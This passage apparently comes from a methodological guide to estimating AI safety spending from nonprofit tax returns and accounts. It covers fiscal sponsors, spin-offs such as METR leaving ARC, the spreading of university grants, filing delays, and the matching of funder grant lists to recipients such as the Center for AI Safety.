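Ashgro spent $2.67 million in 2024, according to Siviq. Of this, $30,000 went to Effective Ventures' US charity on behalf of Timaeus, and $10,320 went to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI). Subtracting both leaves $2.63 million. Another $29,960 in foreign grants should stay in the total unless the estimate also includes the recipients' accounts.

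Ashgro's total is fairly reliable, since it had an audit and nearly all its work fits the definition. The division between projects is less clear. Apart Research, the first program the return describes, cost $520,593, or about a fifth of all spending. Ashgro held $2.91 million in restricted money at the end of the year, but Form 990 gives a single restricted balance, so outsiders can't tell which projects held it. That balance can also be wrong. The 2023 return showed no restricted money, but the audit later reclassified $1.52 million of the $1.64 million in net assets as restricted.

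Ashgro typically charges 5% to 10% of a project's revenue. Its management expenses in 2024 were $351,838, or 8.3% of total revenue, so the fee appears to roughly cover the cost of running the sponsor.

Ashgro spent five times as much in 2024 as in 2023, but the projects it hosts may not have grown that fast. A project that moves to Ashgro from another sponsor raises Ashgro's spending without raising the field's total.

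To find figures for a single project, an estimator can start with the funders. Grantable's *Ashgro Inc* lists two 2024 grants from Manifold for Charity, $58,900 for Apart and $57,367 for AI Safety Camp. It also lists $658,705 from Effective Ventures' US charity for "research and collaboration on AI alignment", a description that could fit several projects. Ashgro advises searching for its name in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list of recommendations to find examples of projects it sponsors.

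The sponsor's own name can also change. Charity Navigator's page *Sangro Inc* lists the same tax number and mission statement as Ashgro's. Searching by tax number keeps a renamed organization from being missed or counted as two.

### Other sponsors

Manifund, whose legal name is Manifold for Charity, is a website where people raise money for projects, many of them in AI safety. When a donor gives to Apart through Manifund, both Manifund and Apart's fiscal sponsor, Ashgro, count the gift as income. Adding Apart's own fundraising total would count it a third time. Manifund's project pages show where the money went better than its tax return does, because the return lists organizations that receive larger grants but not individuals.

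BERI provides free services and support to university groups that work on existential risk, and most of its spending no longer takes the form of grants. Intellispect's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* counts $5.9 million in grants since 2018. In 2023, however, BERI made only two grants, totaling about $66,000, according to Grantable's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. Its total expenses the year before were $3.4 million.

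Lucidodata's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* lists machine learning engineers and at least one co-director of MATS, the training program, among BERI's highest-paid employees in 2023. MATS has since become a separate organization, so its costs may appear in BERI's return for one year and in its own for another. BERI supports work on several existential risks, and job titles aren't enough to determine what share of its spending concerns AI. The safest estimate of BERI's AI safety spending in 2022 is a range from zero to $3.4 million, with the true figure probably in the upper half.

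Filings are also a poor guide to who funds BERI. Grantable's funding profile of BERI attributes $12.9 million of the $19.6 million in grants it found for 2020–2024 to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. The EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* says Jaan Tallinn gave more than $7 million up to July 2022. Much of this may be the same money, given through the foundation on Tallinn's advice.

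Rethink Priorities, a research charity that also works on animal welfare and global health, fiscally sponsored Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, and Apollo Research in their early years. Counting all of its spending would greatly overstate AI safety funding, but leaving it out would omit both groups' first years. The sponsorship may also explain why Apollo's early money is so hard to find in British company accounts. Effective Ventures' UK charity granted Rethink Priorities £539,871 in the year to June 2024, but its list of grants doesn't show which project received the money.

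The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) also long housed another project, Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion forum LessWrong and an event venue in Berkeley. Someone who knows CFAR only for its rationality workshops could leave out its return and so miss the forum and venue. If the return is included, its contributions line excludes the fees that the venue earns from customers, but its total expenses include the cost of earning them.

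### METR's separation from the Alignment Research Center

When a project leaves its parent organization, the parent's spending appears to fall and the project appears to be a new organization with no earlier spending. A yearly series for either one breaks at that point.

METR announced in September 2023 that it would leave ARC. On 4 December, its *Updates* described METR as spinning off into a standalone nonprofit. According to the tax returns, the two separated financially later. METR's first return with figures is for 2024, and ARC transferred $4,553,935 to it that year.

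| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC's expenses, as reported | $1.4M | $6.27M | $9.05M |
| ARC's expenses without the transfer | $1.4M | $6.27M | $4.50M |
| METR's expenses | – | – | $8.23M |
| Both, without the transfer | $1.4M | $6.27M | $12.73M |

The ARC figures come from Intellispect's *Alignment Research Center* for 2022 and Grantable's *Alignment Research Center* for the other years. ARC's reported expenses grew by 44% in 2024, but excluding the transfer they fell by 28% because the team left during the year. Together, the two organizations spent about twice as much on the work as ARC had in 2023, an increase that neither percentage reflects.

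Staff pay helps date the move. METR's 2024 return on ProPublica lists six people whom a related organization also paid that year:

| | Paid by METR | Paid by the related organization |
|---|---|---|
| Emma Abele | $190,395 | $52,375 |
| Tao Lin | $184,335 | $84,127 |
| Elizabeth Barnes | $172,737 | $75,637 |
| Chris Painter | $167,556 | $84,123 |
| Hjalmar Wijk | $160,170 | $67,212 |
| Kyle Scott | $141,577 | $94,127 |
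| Total | $1,016,770 | $457,601 |

The related organization is clearly ARC, whose own return lists Scott at exactly $94,127. Lucidodata's *Alignment Research Center* shows Barnes, Wijk and Scott on ARC's pay list in 2023.

ARC paid 31% of the six people's combined salaries in 2024. If their pay was steady, they moved to METR's payroll around the end of April. METR's 2024 expenses would then include only about eight months of the team's salaries, and ARC's would include the other four. If the team's other costs moved at the same time, METR's expenses would be about 45% higher in 2025 than in 2024 even if its monthly spending stayed the same.

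Each organization's expenses include only what it paid, so adding their expenses doesn't count these salaries twice. Adding up the pay tables would count them twice. For example, Scott's $94,127 appears as pay on ARC's return and as pay from a related organization on METR's.

Commercial databases can also put the transfer in the wrong year. Kindora's *Alignment Research Center* dates it to 2025, while Grantable places it in the 2024 return. Using Kindora's date would leave the double counting in the 2024 total and wrongly subtract $4.6 million from 2025.

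### Constellation and Redwood Research

Constellation's separation from Redwood Research was less tidy. Redwood's total expenses fell steeply after 2023, partly because it lost the shared office, so the totals alone make it look as if the research group nearly collapsed.

Redwood's pay lists on ProPublica show that the Constellation office was part of Redwood before the two separated. The 2022 list includes James Bregan as "Head of Constellation Operations", paid $234,234. In 2023, Redwood paid him $145,833 and a related organization, presumably Constellation, paid him $103,953.

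The first amount is seven-twelfths of $250,000, which suggests that he left Redwood's payroll at the end of July. Redwood paid its board chair, Nathaniel Thomas, $183,333, which is two-thirds of $275,000 and suggests that he left the payroll a month later. The related organization paid Thomas $91,091, which brought his pay for the year to within $100 of what Redwood alone had paid him in 2022.

These dates show when the organizations separated but not how much the office had cost. Redwood's total for 2022 covers both research and the office, so comparing it with the 2024 total exaggerates the decline in research. A better series adds Redwood's and Constellation's totals for each year and subtracts the transfers between them. This series covers the same activities throughout, although it doesn't separate research from office space.

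### Projects leaving Effective Ventures

Effective Ventures' UK charity is going through many such breaks at once, because its trustees decided in November 2023 to turn all its projects into independent organizations. GovAI left on 15 November 2024. In 2025, Forethought left on 28 February, 80,000 Hours on 31 March, and Non-Trivial, a fellowship for teenagers, on 11 April.

The charity's average number of employees fell from 109 to 68 in the year to June 2025, and its income from Open Philanthropy, its largest funder, fell from £14.4 million to £7.1 million. At least part of the decline occurred because projects left the charity and could receive their grants directly, so the charity's accounts alone are not enough to tell whether Open Philanthropy cut its support for these projects.

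A project that leaves its sponsor may take its remaining money with it, which inflates the sponsor's spending on the project for that year. In the year Non-Trivial left, the charity gave it a grant of £305,889, which was most of the £501,328 the charity spent from Non-Trivial's fund. The new organization presumably recorded the grant as income.

Spending from GovAI's fund in its last months may include a similar transfer. The fund spent about £204,000 a month in the year to June 2024 and about £310,000 a month from then until GovAI left. The team was growing, but the fund also ended with a balance of exactly zero, which would be consistent with transferring out the remaining money. The list of grants doesn't name GovAI, so the increase could reflect faster spending, a transfer recorded under a broader heading, or both.

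Half of the earlier year's spending plus everything spent from July to mid-November gives £2.6 million for GovAI in calendar year 2024, not counting the last six weeks. If spending had stayed at £204,000 a month, the total for the same period would be about £2.1 million. The difference is a reasonable estimate of the uncertainty. Figures for the last six weeks have to come from GovAI's own organizations.

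### University centers

Funding for a university center is even harder to find than funding for a sponsored project. Universities publish accounts for the whole institution, and a center with a dozen researchers is too small to appear in them. Georgetown University, for example, is a private nonprofit that files Form 990, but the return covers more than $1 billion of revenue and doesn't separate out the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) is at Berkeley, a public university that doesn't file Form 990.

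The best substitute is usually the funder's grant, spread over its term. The grant record gives the amount and the number of years, and dividing one by the other avoids putting several years of work into the year of the award. For a grant that starts partway through a year, the amount for each calendar year is:

grant × months of the term that fall in that year ÷ total months in the term

Open Philanthropy's $11 million grant to CHAI in 2021 covers five years, or 60 months, so it comes to about $183,000 a month. The results depend on the starting date, as two possible dates show:

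| Year | Whole grant in year of award | Spread from January 2021 | Spread from July 2021 | CHAI's own figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $11.0M | $2.2M | $1.1M | $1.25M spent |
| 2022 | – | $2.2M | $2.2M | $1.75M planned |
| 2023 | – | $2.2M | $2.2M | – |
| 2024 | – | $2.2M | $2.2M | – |
| 2025 | – | $2.2M | $2.2M | – |
| 2026 | – | – | $1.1M | – |

CHAI's own figures, given to Larks, provide a rough test. Spreading the grant from January overstates 2021 spending by $0.95 million, about a tenth of the error from counting the whole grant in that year.

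Spreading the grant evenly probably dates the spending too early. Centers need time to recruit students and staff, and Farquhar's schedule for university grantees assumed no spending in the year of the award. If CHAI spent $1.25 million of the grant in 2021 and $1.75 million in 2022, it would have to spend $2.67 million a year from 2023 to finish by the end of 2025. Universities can also ask a funder for more time, so the last of the money might be spent in 2026 or later. CHAI had other donors, so the grant may have paid for less of the early spending than this calculation assumes.

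If a center publishes its actual spending, that figure is better than an estimate made by spreading its grants over the years they cover. It has to replace the grants in the total, since adding both would count the same work twice. BERI's expenses already include the cost of its help for university groups, so an estimator should subtract that cost from a center's budget if the center has listed it there.

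Deciding what counts as AI safety can affect an estimate more than deciding how to spread a grant across years. Open Philanthropy's founding grant to CSET in 2019 was $55 million over five years, or $11 million a year, five times the yearly amount for CHAI. Much of CSET's research is about national security and competition in technology. Counting a quarter of the grant as AI safety gives $2.75 million a year, and counting all of it gives $11 million. That difference of $8.25 million a year is far larger than any plausible error in spreading CHAI's grant across years.

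The method also assumes that the center stays open until the grant ends. FHI and the Global Priorities Institute, both at Oxford, have closed. Effective Ventures' UK charity held £760,174 for the Global Priorities Institute in June 2024. Over the next year, the fund spent only £4,213 but recorded income of minus £487,802. Central charges alone are unlikely to explain such a large negative figure, so most of the money probably went back to donors or to other projects. Spreading the original gift over several years would have counted this money as research that the institute never did.

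## How late filings appear and how to fill the missing years

Even organizations that file full accounts under their own names file them late. The filing lag, the time between the end of a fiscal year and the publication of the accounts, is often a year or more for a US nonprofit, so a total for last year always has gaps.

### Deadlines in the US and UK

Form 990 is due on the 15th day of the fifth month after the fiscal year ends, according to the IRS's *Annual exempt organization return*, which is 15 May for an organization whose year ends in December. Filing Form 8868 automatically extends the deadline by six months. A deadline that falls on a weekend or holiday moves to the next business day, and the IRS's *Exempt Organization Return Due Dates* applies this to extended deadlines too. Extended returns for calendar year 2025 are therefore due on 16 November 2026, because the 15th is a Sunday.

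Charities in England and Wales have ten months after their financial year ends to file with the Charity Commission, and private companies have nine months to file with Companies House. A new company whose first accounts cover more than 12 months normally has 21 months from the day it was formed. GovAI's UK company was formed in August 2024, so it had until May 2026 to file accounts for its first 17 months.

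The IRS also takes time to release the returns it receives. In early February 2026, it said it updated its data files monthly, but the latest batch of electronic returns was from 17 December. In early July, the latest batch it listed was May's.

This is the timetable for 2025 accounts as it would look to someone working in mid-December 2026:

| Date | Event | Public by mid-December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
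| 31 December 2025 | Fiscal year ends for most groups | – |
| 15 May 2026 | US returns due without an extension | Nearly all |
| 30 September 2026 | UK company accounts due | Yes, if on time |
| 31 October 2026 | UK charity accounts due | Yes, if on time |
| 16 November 2026 | US returns due with an extension | Some |
| January–February 2027 | Most returns filed in November appear | No |
| 17 May 2027 | Extended deadline for US groups whose year ran from July 2025 to June 2026 | No |

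A total compiled that December would include fairly complete British figures for 2025 but lack many of the American ones. The latest year with nearly complete figures for both countries would be 2024. Waiting until the end of February would probably improve the 2025 total more than any method of estimating the missing returns.

### How long real filings took

The IRS received the Center for AI Safety's return for 2022 on 15 November 2023, the last day of the extension. Cause IQ posted the figures on 9 January 2024, 55 days later and just over a year after the fiscal year ended. At the same pace, a return filed on 16 November 2026 would appear around 10 January 2027.

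Databases can also add delays. In November 2025, Cause IQ's page for the center still ended with 2022, although the extended deadline for the 2023 return had passed a year earlier. The site was probably behind, since figures for the center's 2024 fiscal year are available elsewhere. It is worth checking several databases before concluding that an organization hasn't filed.

METR's 2025 return was still missing from ProPublica in late August 2026, but it wasn't necessarily late. With an extension, METR would still have had almost three months to file.

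Audited statements can appear sooner than tax returns, but not reliably. MIRI's auditor signed the 2024 statements on 4 June 2025, more than five months before the extended deadline for the tax return. The auditor signed the 2023 statements on 18 October 2024, only four weeks before that year's deadline. The 2024 statements were on MIRI's website by November 2025, but the signature date doesn't show when MIRI posted them, so they may have become public much less than five months before the return was due.

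### Delays at the IRS

The lag can get much worse, as it did during the pandemic years. *Where are the 2019 (and 2020) 990s?* (Koob, 2021) reports that by April 2021, Candid, a nonprofit that collects Form 990s, had received 348,330 returns for 2019, about half the number it expected. According to ProPublica's *Nonprofit Explorer Adds a Million New Form 990s*, the IRS moved to a new release system in January 2022 and accidentally published some confidential forms. It discovered the mistake that August and released very little for the next eight months.

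In May 2023 the IRS released about a million files in two weeks. Ward and Clerkin (2023) report in *The 990s are here* that Candid held about 60,000 returns for 2021 and 2022 before the release and more than 800,000 after it. Someone estimating AI safety spending for 2021 would have found very few of the returns in April 2023 and nearly all of them in June.

Staff cuts since January 2025 removed 723 employees, about 32%, from the IRS division that oversees nonprofits, according to *Statistical Trends of the Tax Exempt and Government Entities Division* (2026), a report by the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration (TIGTA). A government shutdown that began in October 2025 also closed most of the IRS for 24 business days. TIGTA reports growing inventories of unprocessed returns but doesn't measure any delay in publishing Form 990s.

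FedScoop, a news site that covers government technology, reported that IRS inventories were 129% above their pre-pandemic level. That figure covers IRS processing in general, so it can't be converted into weeks of delay for nonprofit filings. Most nonprofits must file electronically, so their returns should avoid the slowest paper processing.

Problems with downloads are better documented. The Aspen Institute's *Comments on U.S. Tax-Exempt Income Tax Return, Form 990 Series* (2025), by a group of researchers and data providers, reports that the IRS's download page was out of service for about a month in 2025 and that bulk PDF files had been unavailable since February. By September, however, the IRS was again releasing the machine-readable files regularly.

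Candid's later counts suggest that the 2025–2026 delay was much milder than the pandemic delay. *Who funds your nonprofit?* (Uchida, 2026) gives a usual total of almost 700,000 returns per tax year and shows about 600,000 for 2024. If Candid already held those returns in January 2026, it had roughly 86% of the total 13 months after the end of 2024, whereas it had only half of the 2019 returns 16 months after the end of that year. But Uchida warns that the IRS can take up to two years to publish a return.

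### Fiscal years that don't match the calendar

Many organizations end their year in March, June or September. To estimate their spending in a calendar year, one can combine parts of two fiscal years:

calendar-year spending = (m ÷ 12) × spending in the fiscal year ending that year + ((12 − m) ÷ 12) × spending in the next fiscal year

Here m is the number of the month in which the fiscal year ends, so it is 3 for March and 6 for June.

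Suppose a British charity spends £1.2 million in the year to March 2025 and £2.0 million in the year to March 2026. Its spending for calendar year 2025 is 3/12 of £1.2 million plus 9/12 of £2.0 million, or £1.8 million. Using only the year to March 2025 would give a figure a third too low.

The formula assumes that spending is even within each fiscal year, but it also gives the right answer if monthly spending rises by a constant amount. Faster growth causes only a small error. For an organization with a June year-end whose spending doubles every year, the result is 6% too high.

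Waiting for the second set of accounts is the larger problem. The charity's accounts for the year to March 2026 aren't due until the end of January 2027, so in December 2026 an estimator might have data for only the first three months of 2025.

A return can also be assigned to the wrong year because the IRS names its forms after the year in which a fiscal year begins, while ProPublica uses the year in which it ends. A return covering July 2025 to June 2026 is therefore on a 2025 form but appears under 2026 on ProPublica.

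### How much the lag hides in a growing field

Old data understate current spending if the field is growing. If spending grows at a rate g per year and the newest data are L years old, current spending is (1 + g)^L times the figure in the data. With a two-year lag, the effect is:

| Yearly growth | Factor | Share of current spending in the data | Current spending if the data show $100M |
|---|---|---|---|
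| 20% | 1.2² = 1.44 | 69% | $144M |
| 40% | 1.4² = 1.96 | 51% | $196M |
| 100% | 2² = 4 | 25% | $400M |

L is two years when a 2024 total is used to estimate a 2026 total. For the rate of spending on a particular day, L is measured from the middle of the fiscal year, because a yearly total reflects the average rate over twelve months. In late August 2026, L for METR's newest return was therefore nearly 2.2 years, even though the year it covered had ended 20 months earlier. If METR's spending had been growing by 40% a year, its rate by then would have been slightly more than double the 2024 figure.

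Choosing g is difficult because the returns that would show recent growth are missing. Taking g from older returns assumes growth hasn't changed, but funders' announcements for 2025 suggest it may have sped up.

### Ways to fill the gap

| Method | What it assumes | When it is available |
|---|---|---|
| Audited statements | The organization has an audit and publishes it | Five to ten months after year-end, judging by MIRI |
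| Staff growth | Spending per employee stays the same | At any time, if staff lists are current |
| Funders' recent grants | Groups spend grants on a predictable schedule and have few unlisted donors | Usually within months of the award |
| Trend projection | Spending keeps growing at its recent rate | Once two earlier years are public |

Of these sources, only audited statements give actual spending for the missing year, but not every group has an audit, and Redwood had none for 2024. A researcher can instead ask the organization for its return, since US law requires nonprofits to provide copies of recent returns on request. This avoids the IRS's publication delay but doesn't help if the organization hasn't filed yet.

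The staff method scales an organization's last known spending in proportion to its number of employees. Redwood had 38 employees in 2022 and six in 2024, so its 2022 expenses of $12.76 million give an estimate of $2.0 million for 2024. Its actual expenses were $2.9 million, or $2.2 million excluding grants to others. The method would have shown most of the fall in Redwood's spending, which a projection from earlier spending would have missed.

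Estimating spending from staff growth works badly when grants make up much of an organization's spending. The Cooperative AI Foundation grew from five employees to six, which implied a 20% rise in spending for 2024, but its spending fell by 26%. Both tests use staff numbers from the organizations' own filings, so an estimator who had to count names on a website would probably do worse.

Funders' recent grants show new money early, but they are little help with groups living on reserves, as Redwood and MIRI were in 2024. Spreading earlier multi-year grants over their terms would help, but only for donors whose grants are public. As with grants to companies, the part of the estimate filled in from funders' grant records can't be used to check the funders' total.

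### Testing the trend method on 2024

Suppose that an estimator in early 2025 had figures for 2022 and 2023 and needed a total for 2024. The simplest guess is that spending in 2024 was the same as in 2023. The trend method instead assumes that it grew by the same percentage as the year before. Five cases with known figures allow a comparison:

| Organization | 2022 | 2023 | 2024, projected | 2024, actual |
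|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $5.3M | $6.9M | $8.9M | $6.5M |
| FLI, without grants to others | $6.3M | $6.5M | $6.7M | $8.9M |
| Center on Long-term Risk | $2.2M | $2.6M | $3.0M | $3.0M |
| ARC and METR combined | $1.4M | $6.3M | $28.1M | $12.7M |
| Redwood | $12.8M | $12.6M | $12.4M | $2.9M |
| Total | $28.0M | $34.8M | $59.1M | $34.1M |

The British figures use the 2024 exchange rate throughout. The ARC and METR row leaves out the transfer between them, while Redwood's row includes its transfers to Constellation.

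Projecting each organization's spending separately overestimates the total by 73%, mostly because ARC's spending more than quadrupled in 2023 and the method applies the same growth again. The combined total grew by 24% in 2023, and projecting another 24% gives $43.3 million, which is 27% too high. Assuming no growth gives $34.8 million, which is 2% too high.

The no-growth guess succeeded only because Redwood's decline happened to offset the growth of the others. Without Redwood, the actual total for 2024 is $31.2 million. The no-growth guess is 29% too low, while projecting the combined total gives $32.4 million, which is 4% too high. Removing one organization reverses which method looks better, so five cases are too few to show which would work best for the whole field. They do show that projecting a group's total is safer than adding up separate projections, because one unusual year at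 a small organization can dominate the sum.

MIRI's returns allow a longer test, with the two-year gap that estimators often face. ProPublica has MIRI's expenses for every year from 2010 to 2024. For each year from 2013 on, one can estimate expenses as if the newest return were two years old, either by reusing its figure or by projecting the latest growth rate forward two years.

| MIRI, 2013–2024 | Reuse the old figure | Project the trend |
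|---|---|---|
| Median error, in either direction | 42% | 69% |
| Largest error | 65% too low | 199% too high |
| Years in which it was closer | 8 of 12 | 4 of 12 |

The old figure was too low in nine of the 12 years, as expected for a growing organization. But projecting the trend was usually less accurate, because MIRI's growth in one year did little to predict its growth over the next two. For example, its spending rose by 65% in 2019, and projecting that rate gives $16.5 million for 2021, when MIRI spent $6.8 million. A single organization's spending varies more than a field's, so this test probably exaggerates the error in a projected field total.

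A reasonable way to report a missing year is to give a range from the last known total to the projected combined total, then replace the estimates with real figures as accounts arrive. In the five-case test, the range would have been $34.8 million to $43.3 million, and the actual total of $34.1 million was just below it. Without Redwood, the range would have been $22.2 million to $32.4 million, which includes the actual total of $31.2 million.

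### Organizations with no first return

New groups are missing altogether until they first file. The Center for AI Safety was formed in April 2022, but its first figures didn't reach Cause IQ until 21 months later. By then it had received at least $6.66 million. A US group formed in July 2025 with a June year-end could be missing for even longer, since its first return might not be due until May 2027.

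Staff growth and trend projection can't estimate the spending of new organizations, because both start from an organization's earlier spending. METR's team could be included in the 2024 projection only because it had been part of ARC. The growth formula also misses new organizations if g comes only from those that already file. In a field with many new groups, it will then understate current spending even if g is right for the older ones.

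An estimator can look for new groups in funders' lists and staff directories, then estimate their spending from their headcount. At the $240,000 to $495,000 per person used earlier, a new ten-person group would add $2.4 million to $5.0 million for a full year, or half that if it began work in July. The estimator should also check for closures, because carrying forward the last return of a group that has shut down overstates spending. A missing return doesn't prove that a group has closed, since the IRS automatically revokes an organization's exemption only after it has failed to file for three years in a row.

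## Matching funders' grant lists to recipients' filings

A recipient's tax return gives the total it received in contributions but rarely names the donors. But many donors are foundations or charities, and their own returns name the organizations they paid. Comparing the two sets of returns shows how much of a recipient's income came from funders already included in a funder-side estimate.

### Grant lists in US returns

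Private foundations, which usually get their money from one person, family or company, list every grant they paid on Form 990-PF. Public charities list their domestic grants on Schedule I of Form 990 and report their foreign grants on Schedule F.

| | Form 990-PF | Form 990, Schedule I |
|---|---|---|
| Organizations listed | All that the foundation paid | US organizations that got more than $5,000 |
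| Recipient's tax number | Not given | Given |
| Individuals | Named | Only the number of people and the total |
| Promised but unpaid grants | In a separate list | Included in the first year under accrual accounting |

Funders' grant lists can include grants to individuals, which wouldn't appear in any recipient organization's filings or accounts. Good Ventures Foundation's *Return of Private Foundation or Section 4947(a)(1) Trust Treated as Private Foundation* for July 2022 to June 2023 lists 25 people who received about $1.7 million in total through its "AI Fellows Program".

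The return also contains several totals that are easy to confuse:

| Good Ventures, year to June 2023 | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Total expenses | $423.4M | Grants on its books, taxes and running costs |
| Grants on its books | $369.4M | New promises as well as payments |
| Charitable disbursements | $337.7M | Grants paid, plus the cost of making them |
| Grants paid | $320.9M | Money that recipients received |
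| Approved for future payment | $134.7M | Promises still unpaid at the end of the year |

Only the last two are broken down by recipient. The summary figures in ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* include total expenses and charitable disbursements but not grants paid, so an estimator has to open the tax return to find that amount.

Good Ventures also funds global health, farm animal welfare and scientific research, and the stated purpose of a grant doesn't always show which cause it belongs to. For example, the return lists four payments totaling $26.7 million to the RAND Corporation, a large policy research institute, all for "general support". The funder's website is a better source than the return for identifying a grant's cause, though the return is better for confirming the payment.

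Without tax numbers, an estimator has to match recipients by name and address. Effective Ventures' US charity appears in the list under both its old name, Centre for Effective Altruism USA, and its new one. Someone who searched only for the new name would find $4.9 million and miss $13.6 million. Similar names can also lead an estimator to count another organization's grants. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received $1.25 million, but the list also includes $3 million for the ARC Research Institute, a separate organization in Palo Alto.

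### Why recipients' returns leave out their donors

US tax law requires nonprofits to make their returns public but lets them withhold contributors' names and addresses, unless the organization is a private foundation or a political organization. The usual reason for the exemption is privacy, since donors to an unpopular cause might face harassment and some people don't want other charities to ask them for money.

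Good Ventures is a private foundation, so its donors are public. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave it $1.91 billion that year, almost all of it in shares. The only other donor listed is the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which gave $161,864. FLI is the kind of organization that receives grants, and it is an unlikely donor to a foundation this rich. The payment may have been a return of unspent grant money, but the tax return doesn't include a reason.

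### Who pays the grants that Coefficient Giving announces

When Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy, it described its awards as recommendations. For example, the $5.16 million that it recommended for the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) in November 2022 came from Good Ventures. A search of tax returns for Open Philanthropy as the payer would miss this grant. Good Ventures' website lists many of the same awards, so adding the two funders' lists would count those awards twice.

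An award that is missing from Good Ventures' list could still have been paid by another organization. Good Ventures' return names a related nonprofit, the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, that files separately.

Donors are harder to identify when they give through donor-advised funds. Suppose someone puts $1 million into an account at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and recommends giving it to CAIS. The community foundation reports the grant to CAIS as its own on Schedule I, and the public copies of both organizations' returns omit the donor's name. If the donor were a private foundation, its Form 990-PF would list the community foundation but might not mention CAIS. Adding the private foundation's grant to the community foundation's grant would count the same money twice.

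### The Center for AI Safety, 2022–2024

CAIS reported revenue of $6.66 million in 2022, $16.1 million in 2023 and $10.2 million in 2024. Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, a compilation of grants from other organizations' returns, finds these sources:

| Payer | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures | $9,185,729 | – |
| Silicon Valley Community Foundation | $1,455,200 | $1,050,540 |
| Georgetown University | – | $360,869 |
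| OpenAI's nonprofit foundation | – | $333,333 |
| Vanguard Charitable | – | $216,000 |
| Manifold for Charity (Manifund) | – | $190,000 |
| Three smaller payers | $50,000 | $151,000 |
| Total | $10,690,929 | $2,301,742 |

The $13.0 million total is 49% of CAIS's revenue for the two years. The share fell from about two-thirds in 2023 to less than a quarter in 2024.

Even when the payer is named, the original donor is often unidentified. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation, Vanguard Charitable and Daffy, one of the smaller payers, all offer donor-advised funds, and together they account for 74% of the money that didn't come from Good Ventures. Georgetown's payment is a "subaward", which means Georgetown passed on part of a grant from someone else.

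#### Open Philanthropy's four awards

Good Ventures' return confirms the $9,185,729, which consists of two payments for general support. Open Philanthropy recommended two other grants to CAIS, however, and Grantable has neither:

| Award date | Amount | Purpose | Evidence of payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | $5,160,000 | General support | Good Ventures, year to June 2023 |
| February 2023 | $1,433,000 | Philosophy fellowship, a workshop and competition prizes | None found |
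| April 2023 | $4,025,729 | General support | Good Ventures, year to June 2023 |
| October 2023 | $1,866,559 | Exit grant for about a year of operations | None found |
| Total | $12,485,288 | | $9,185,729 |

Good Ventures lists the February award on its website, but its tax return for that year doesn't list the award as either paid or unpaid. Open Philanthropy says the award supported prizes at a conference in 2022, so someone may have paid for part of that work earlier or through another organization.

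The October award falls in Good Ventures' next fiscal year. Grantable's data from the return for that year include 493 grants worth $357.5 million, but Grantable matched none of them to CAIS. Another organization may have paid the exit grant, or Grantable may have failed to match it.

The Silicon Valley Community Foundation paid $1,455,200 in 2023, which is enough to include the February award. But its payments over both years total $2.5 million, so they can't include all $3.3 million of the two missing awards.

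#### When CAIS recorded the larger grant

Good Ventures' return doesn't show the date it paid the $5.16 million, but it must have done so between the award in November 2022 and the end of June 2023. If CAIS signed an unconditional agreement in 2022, it should have recorded the grant that year, and the grant would account for 77% of its $6,658,500 in 2022 contributions.

A claim in FTX's bankruptcy case makes that less certain. In October 2023, FTX's lawyers told the court that the exchange had paid CAIS $6.5 million between May and September 2022. That amount alone would be 98% of the year's contributions, so the return can't include both amounts in full.

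The balance sheet is also too small to include both. According to Cause IQ, CAIS spent only $816,760 in 2022 and had $5.94 million in assets at the end of the year. If it began with nothing, its liabilities were only about $100,000, so it hadn't recorded a large debt to FTX.

CAIS may therefore have recorded the Good Ventures grant in 2023, perhaps because it signed the agreement then. Or most of the FTX money may have gone to another organization that was handling CAIS's finances, or CAIS may have returned it before the end of 2022. The contributions line doesn't show which of these happened.

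#### Other missing sources

Cause IQ also lists a $909,000 grant from Founders Pledge that Grantable doesn't have. Impala's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, a machine-written summary, names the National Philanthropic Trust as a major funder but gives no amount. The trust, which also offers donor-advised funds, isn't in Grantable's list.

Adding up all three years avoids having to decide when CAIS recorded the $5.16 million. CAIS's revenue over those years was $33.0 million. Grantable's list, the two missing Open Philanthropy awards and the Founders Pledge grant come to $17.2 million, or 52% of that revenue. If CAIS recorded all of the FTX money as income, the total rises to $23.7 million, or 72%, which leaves $9.3 million without a named source.

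These totals exclude the CAIS Action Fund, a separate political organization. Its figures on Siviq imply revenue of $0.72 million in 2023 and $3.58 million in 2024. An estimator who matched only the first part of the name could easily include grants to it in a total for CAIS.

### Differences in timing

A funder's payment schedule may not match the grant's term. According to Good Ventures, ARC's $1.25 million grant was for two years, but the foundation paid all of it in the fiscal year of the award. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington policy institute, received $1.53 million for AI policy work that year and was due another $3.28 million later. If the grant had no conditions, the institute would have recorded $4.82 million at once, about three times what it had received.

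These payment records can improve estimates for university centers. Spreading CHAI's $11 million grant evenly over its term gave an estimate of $2.2 million a year. Good Ventures paid Berkeley $2,123,236 for the center in the year to June 2023, 3% less than that estimate.

The same method does much worse for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Its $55 million founding grant averages $11 million a year, but Good Ventures paid $17.9 million for the center that year. The payment may include a later award, which an estimator who looked up only the founding grant would miss.

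The list of future payments is less reliable. It omits CHAI, even though the center's grant had about two years left. Good Ventures may have treated later installments as conditional, or another organization may have taken over the payments.

### Payments through intermediaries

A funder's website often lists a grant under the project's name, while its tax return lists the organization that received the money. Good Ventures' website lists a $100,000 award to the Responsible AI Collaborative for a database of AI incidents. Its tax return lists $100,000 for the same purpose but gives Players Philanthropy Fund, a fiscal sponsor, as the recipient. Someone who matched the two lists only by recipient would count this grant twice.

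A funder can also split one award into two payments. In February 2023 the website listed $3,150,000 for two grantmaking funds at EA Funds, a project of Effective Ventures. The return shows $1,500,000 to Effective Ventures' UK charity and $1,650,000 to its US charity for those funds. The payments add up exactly to the amount listed, so they are almost certainly that award.

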